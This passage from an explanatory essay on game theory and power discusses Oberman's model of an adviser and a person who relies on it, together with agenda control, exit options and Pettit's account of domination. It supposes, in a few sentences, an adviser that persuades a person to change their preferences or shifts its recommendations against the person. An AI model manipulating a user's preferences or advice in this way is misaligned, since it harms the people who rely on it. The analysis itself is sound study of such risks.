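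The model leaves out people who reason from advice instead of just following or ignoring it. For example, a driver told to turn might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a different route. The model also assumes that reliance doesn't depend on how good the advice is, so bad advice never makes the person more cautious. It assumes that the person's unaided skills stay the same, although people who stop practising usually get worse. Oberman acknowledges these simplifications. The numerical values are illustrative rather than estimated from real users, so the example shows that a threshold can exist but doesn't establish that real advisers become risky after 15 messages.

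The model also leaves out changes in what the person wants. Suppose the adviser persuades someone who valued the hard task to prefer the easy one. Each time they choose the easy task, they lose 1 by their original preferences and nothing by their new ones. Game theory gives a way to calculate both results, but no way to determine which preferences should count.

### Options, exit and domination

Researchers can fill most of the gaps described so far by studying a larger game. They can treat unknown payoffs as different types of follower, add an earlier stage in which both sides may commit, and let reliance, the follower's options and its ability to leave change from round to round.

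If someone removes column L from Conitzer's game before play begins, the follower has to play R, so the leader plays U and gets 3, while the follower gets 0. The leader gets more than the 2.5 from its best commitment, and the follower can no longer guarantee itself 0.5. By Dahl's measure, however, the leader's choice of row now has no power over the follower's action, because the follower would play R anyway, and the power lies instead in the earlier decision to remove L.

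Political scientists call control over which options others can choose from agenda control. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that keeping options from being considered is a form of power that Dahl's approach misses. An analyst can include it by adding a first stage in which one player decides what the other may choose. Dahl's measure then applies to that decision, but somebody also set the rules of this larger game, so the analyst still has to decide where to begin.

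The ability to leave shifts power toward the follower. In the original game, suppose the follower can refuse to play and get 0.8 elsewhere, leaving the leader with nothing. The leader's usual commitment gives the follower only 0.5, so the follower would leave. To keep the follower, the leader has to reduce the probability of U from 50% to 20%. The follower then gets 0.8, and the leader gets 2.2 instead of 2.5. If the leader could charge 0.3 for leaving, it could go back to its usual commitment. A right to leave is worth little to a follower with nowhere better to go. In the duopoly, for example, a firm that leaves the market earns nothing. Oberman's model has no exit, since the person can't dismiss the adviser or switch to a competitor.

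A powerful leader may also treat the follower well, but Oberman writes that kindness does not restore the follower's guarantee. In the example with two tasks, suppose the adviser always recommends the hard one. The person gets 1 every round, as they would have alone, but their guaranteed payoff is still 1 − ε. Someone who follows the advice 60% of the time can be sure of only 0.4 if the adviser changes its recommendations.

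Oberman bases this measure on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. According to Pettit, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. The guaranteed payoff reflects this concern because it is what a person gets if the other side does its worst. It therefore doesn't account for the other side's good intentions or for how unlikely the worst case is. Someone who depends on a reliable doctor may have a low guaranteed payoff and still have good reason to accept the arrangement.

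Game theory can measure how much a leader could harm a follower, but not whether that power is arbitrary in Pettit's sense. A tax office and a protection racket could each demand $1,000 from a shopkeeper and impose the same penalty for refusing. The shopkeeper would have the same options and payoffs in both cases, and so the same best response. Whether the shopkeeper is dominated depends on whether those with the power have to answer to the people they use it on.
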